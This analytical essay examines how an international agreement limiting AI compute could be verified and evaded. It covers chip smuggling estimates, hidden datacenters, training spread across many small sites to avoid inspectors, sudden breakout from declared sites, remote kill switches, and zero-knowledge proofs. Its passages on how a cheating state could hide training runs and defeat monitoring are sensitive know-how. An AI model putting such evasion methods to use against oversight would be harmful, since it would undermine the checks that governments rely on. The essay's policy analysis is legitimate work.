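Smuggling tests how well outsiders can track chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 in breach of American export controls (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, about 45% of the median estimate. Indictments usually come well after the chips have arrived.

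Smugglers have therefore probably already moved more computing power than the hydroelectric project would need. Enforcement was weak, though, and intelligence agencies presumably know more than newspapers do. Under an agreement, inspectors could record every new chip at the factory. But in the supplement's estimate, China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, when there are no inspectors, so any early warning would have to come from sales records and spies. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing power, and that the bureau that runs export controls track where American chips are sold.

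It is hard to notice missing chips without knowing how many there should be. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* stresses that its estimate of China's total could vary widely. By Epoch AI's figures, that total was roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A 25% error would be 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough for the whole secret project.

Smuggling could ruin an agreement even if both governments want it. Kokotajlo points out that China may not know where all the smuggled chips are. In that case, it could not account for them even if it were honest, and the United States would suspect a secret project. He says a deal depends more on China being able to find its own chips than on the United States being able to find them.

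Large datacenters are easier to find than individual chips. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* relays a Bloomberg report, based on plans that local authorities had approved, about projects in Xinjiang and Qinghai. About 80,500 of the chips were to go to a single site, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 36 days. It is encouraging that reporters found these projects, but nobody seems to have been hiding them, and a secret project would have no public planning file.

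Electricity use is harder to hide than paperwork. If an H100 and its share of cooling and other equipment draw about 1.4 kilowatts, 500,000 of them need 700 megawatts, as much as a sizable power station produces. The AI Futures Project put its imaginary datacenter under a dam because the power would not have to cross the public grid. A state could also put chips inside a steelworks that already uses a lot of power. Satellite images might still show new cooling equipment or unusual deliveries, but analysts would need a reason to look there.

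That reason might come from a person. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes legal protection for whistleblowers among its verification tools, so that employees can credibly confirm or contradict their employers' claims. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap but flood analysts with noise and disinformation, making human informants more important. But AI may also help counterintelligence services predict where spies will meet their informants. And *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that AI workers could make it much easier to keep a large engineering project secret.

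### Training spread over many small sites

A cheat could avoid building one conspicuous datacenter by spreading a training run over many small ones. In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the weights, which takes very fast connections. With newer methods such as DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for a while and then sends the others a summary of what changed. Training for Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, used about 20 copies that exchanged updates every 30 steps, with each update compressed 146-fold.

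For a model with a trillion parameters at four bytes each, that compression would shrink an update from 4 terabytes to about 27 gigabytes. If 30 steps take five minutes, a site with a 10-gigabit line could send its update in 22 seconds. Receiving updates from the other sites would take longer, but ordinary commercial connections might well be fast enough. Inspectors could slow this kind of training at a declared site by limiting its connections, but they could not do so at a site they had not found. With a limit of 10 megabytes a second, sending each update would take about 46 minutes, and training would run at a tenth of its normal speed.

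There is little public evidence on how well these methods work for the largest models or with thousands of copies. If they work, 500,000 chips could sit in 50 buildings that each draw 14 megawatts, or in 250 that each draw less than 3. Power readings and satellite images would be much less useful against buildings that look like ordinary factories.

Splitting the project among more sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. If each site has a 1% chance of discovery in a year, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one is 39% with 50 sites and 92% with 250. Every site needs guards, technicians and deliveries, and one discovery could lead to the rest. But if small sites are harder to notice and each has only a 0.1% chance of discovery, the figure for 250 sites falls to 22%. Nobody has good data on which case is closer to the truth.

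A cheat could also divide a run among declared sites. If ten companies each perform 10^25 operations on the same model, each may be under its own limit while the total reaches 10^26. Daley treats this as an accounting problem, because inspectors can see all the work but have to realize that it belongs to a single run.

### A sudden breakout from declared sites

A state could cheat without hiding anything at first. It could let inspectors count every chip, wait until its permitted stock was very large, and then switch all of it to forbidden research overnight.

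Plan A is especially exposed to this because it holds back algorithms while letting the number of chips grow. Davidson reads the plan as letting the world's AI computing power grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

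Better algorithms would accumulate too. Companies could research and publish new methods while the governments decided which were too dangerous to use, so a defector could adopt all the banned ones at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to defect. Davidson thinks this makes the pause unstable, since a government that fears a rival's sudden breakout has a reason to go first.

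A certificate renewed every month would be nearly useless against a 15-day breakout. Kokotajlo argues that monthly audits have the same problem, because a company could start its forbidden work as soon as the auditors left. He proposes publishing the activity logs of research datacenters on a public website in real time, where competitors and foreign governments could read them. That would cut detection time from weeks to perhaps hours. It would also help expose forbidden research disguised as safety work, which a rival company's experts are more likely than a government auditor to recognize.

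Logs help only if they are accurate. Davidson, in the Forethought critique, doubts that monitoring can be reliable enough against a state trying to corrupt it, particularly one that can use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses. He suggests that developers everywhere train their models to refuse such work, but admits this is tricky because people strengthening the monitoring have to look for the same weaknesses.

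### Giving the rival a switch

Even if cheating is detected instantly, the other side still needs time to decide what to do and respond. Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, under which each side can quickly disable the datacenters the other has built since the deal began. This is meant to return both sides roughly to where they were before the deal.

Kokotajlo describes two ways to let each country shut down the other's AI datacenters, and would use both. Engineers could design the chips to stop working unless they keep receiving coded messages from the rival country. Or the United States could build its new datacenters in Mongolia and China could build its in Canada, so that each could seize or destroy the other's without firing missiles at the other's homeland. This would be a considerable improvement on ordinary sabotage, because it would shorten response time, possibly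 to minutes with the coded messages, and because an attack in Mongolia is less likely to start a world war than one in the suburbs of Washington.

Davidson thinks the response could still be too slow. A state planning a breakout could secretly disable the switches, prepare to interfere with enemy forces and fly in troops to defend its datacenters. It could also keep sending out copies of its improving models, so destroying the chips would come too late. He would bar each country from any military presence near its own datacenters. The arrangement is also harder to maintain with more than two powers. If some of Europe's datacenters were within reach of China and others within reach of the United States, neither country alone could stop a European breakout.

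Davidson worries most about whether anyone would use the switch. Fear of retaliation keeps each side from striking under nuclear deterrence, but under mutually assured compute destruction it would keep the victim from stopping the cheat, because the victim would expect to lose its own datacenters in return. The victim might also end up further behind. In Davidson's figures for 2040, China has a bit more than half as much computing power as the United States under the deal. If both sides destroyed their new datacenters, each would fall back on stored chips, and China would have only a tenth as much. The attack would also have to include chip factories and robots, since otherwise the cheat could rebuild quickly, and by then those would make up most of the economy.

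Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge and says it should be, because he does not want governments destroying datacenters over a tariff dispute. He thinks they would do it only to prevent something they feared even more. He concedes that a new American president might decide that superintelligence was now safe to build, while other governments were worried but not worried enough to wreck their economies. The United States would then go ahead, and the other governments would not carry out their threat. He thinks the world would still be better off than in an unrestricted race, because it would have had years to prepare.

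That may be a fair defense of Plan A, but it is a weak basis for deterrence, because a government planning to break out would only have to make its project look tolerable for 15 days.

Davidson suggests removing the hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems attack the datacenters automatically when they detect a violation. But any false alarm would then trigger a catastrophic attack. If the chance of a false alarm were one in a thousand each day, the chance of at least one in a year would be 31%.

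Davidson prefers to freeze the number of chips and allow slow progress in algorithms. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but points out that governments can destroy chips and can't uninvent algorithms. They disagree partly about which kind of cheating is worse. More chips at declared sites make a sudden breakout faster but leave a hidden project further behind. Better algorithms can leak to a hidden project and make its few chips more dangerous. Davidson would reduce leaks with better security and by favoring algorithms that work only on a large scale. He would start with the freeze because adding chips later is much easier than persuading countries to destroy them.

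### Why governments may refuse constant monitoring

Short breakout times call for continuous monitoring, which is the kind governments are least likely to allow. Daley draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare. A state has to see enough to be confident its rival is complying, but what it sees may help it exploit that rival's weaknesses in a later crisis or war.

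Missile silos are comparatively easy to verify because they are large, stay in one place and look like nothing else. Biological weapons are much harder. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a weapon, and the plant around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to any weapon.

A large AI datacenter has some of the advantages of a missile silo for inspectors, since it is a big industrial site that uses a lot of power. But it may be used to serve customers, analyze intelligence and do military work at the same time. To check that a training run stayed under the limit, inspectors might ask how many chips it used, how they were connected, what traffic passed between them and what the chips were doing. Inspectors would also learn how quickly the country could mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks were and which sites mattered to national security.

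Inspection is even more awkward under MAIM, because the rival reading a detailed report on a datacenter has already threatened sabotage and could use the report to plan an attack. This helps deterrence in one respect, since a threat is more credible when the attacker knows where to strike. But a government has little reason to supply the information unless it is confident that compliance will protect it.

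Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder. A government that fears spying restricts the data it provides, so its rival is less sure that it is complying. Better analysis recovers some of the lost certainty, but it also extracts more secrets from the data the rival receives. The inspected government then assumes the worst about what its rival can learn and restricts access further. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country point to the remaining doubt and demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying.

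This argument is plausible, but it does not show how strong the effect would be. It rests on lessons from other kinds of arms control, since no agreement on AI computing exists to test it. The incentives also change with the breakout time. A government that believed its rival could break out in 15 days might accept considerable exposure for a warning. Daley's own example assumes that both governments value such a warning.

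### Checks that reveal only a verdict

Inspectors could address the fear of spying with checks designed to reveal whether a state has complied and as little else as possible. Daley calls this filterability. The inspected state should be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of secrets in six limited verification tasks, but Daley notes that this does not show that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state.

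*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is skeptical of agreements that check only totals, such as the computing power behind a model or the share of chips used for training. These totals reveal little, but a determined cheat has too many ways to break the agreement and still produce the right totals.

A more promising method is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator could use one to prove that an approved model had produced a particular answer without showing anyone the weights. Such a proof can take about a million times as much computing as the work it covers, which is the usual objection to the method, but inspectors need to check only a small random sample. A datacenter that set aside 0.1% of its computing power could prove one token in every billion.

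Under this check, a cheat that faked a billion tokens would have a 63% chance of failing at least one test, and one that faked three billion would have a 95% chance. A datacenter that produced a trillion tokens a day and faked 3% of them would reach three billion faked tokens in under two and a half hours. So the method could in principle be both discreet and fast enough to catch a breakout lasting days.

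This proof method is not ready to use, however. Proving answers in long conversations may take far more computation, and some proof systems have had programming errors that let false statements pass. The proofs also cover only the answers an operator reports, so inspectors would still need sensors to find chips doing unreported work.

Governments would want to test such tools together before relying on them. Daley cites the precedent of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the verification system for the nuclear test ban. That would be too slow for AI, so he proposes short rounds of testing, which could begin as separate national or unofficial exercises.

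Leaders could also take longer to decide if a sealed device reported a violation without revealing the evidence. The accused government would probably blame a fault, and its rival's leaders would have nothing of their own to examine. They could demand a fuller inspection, but a state that needs 15 days to break out would have reason to spend ten of them negotiating over access. A challenge procedure would need a deadline of hours, and the parties would have to agree in advance to treat a refusal as a violation.
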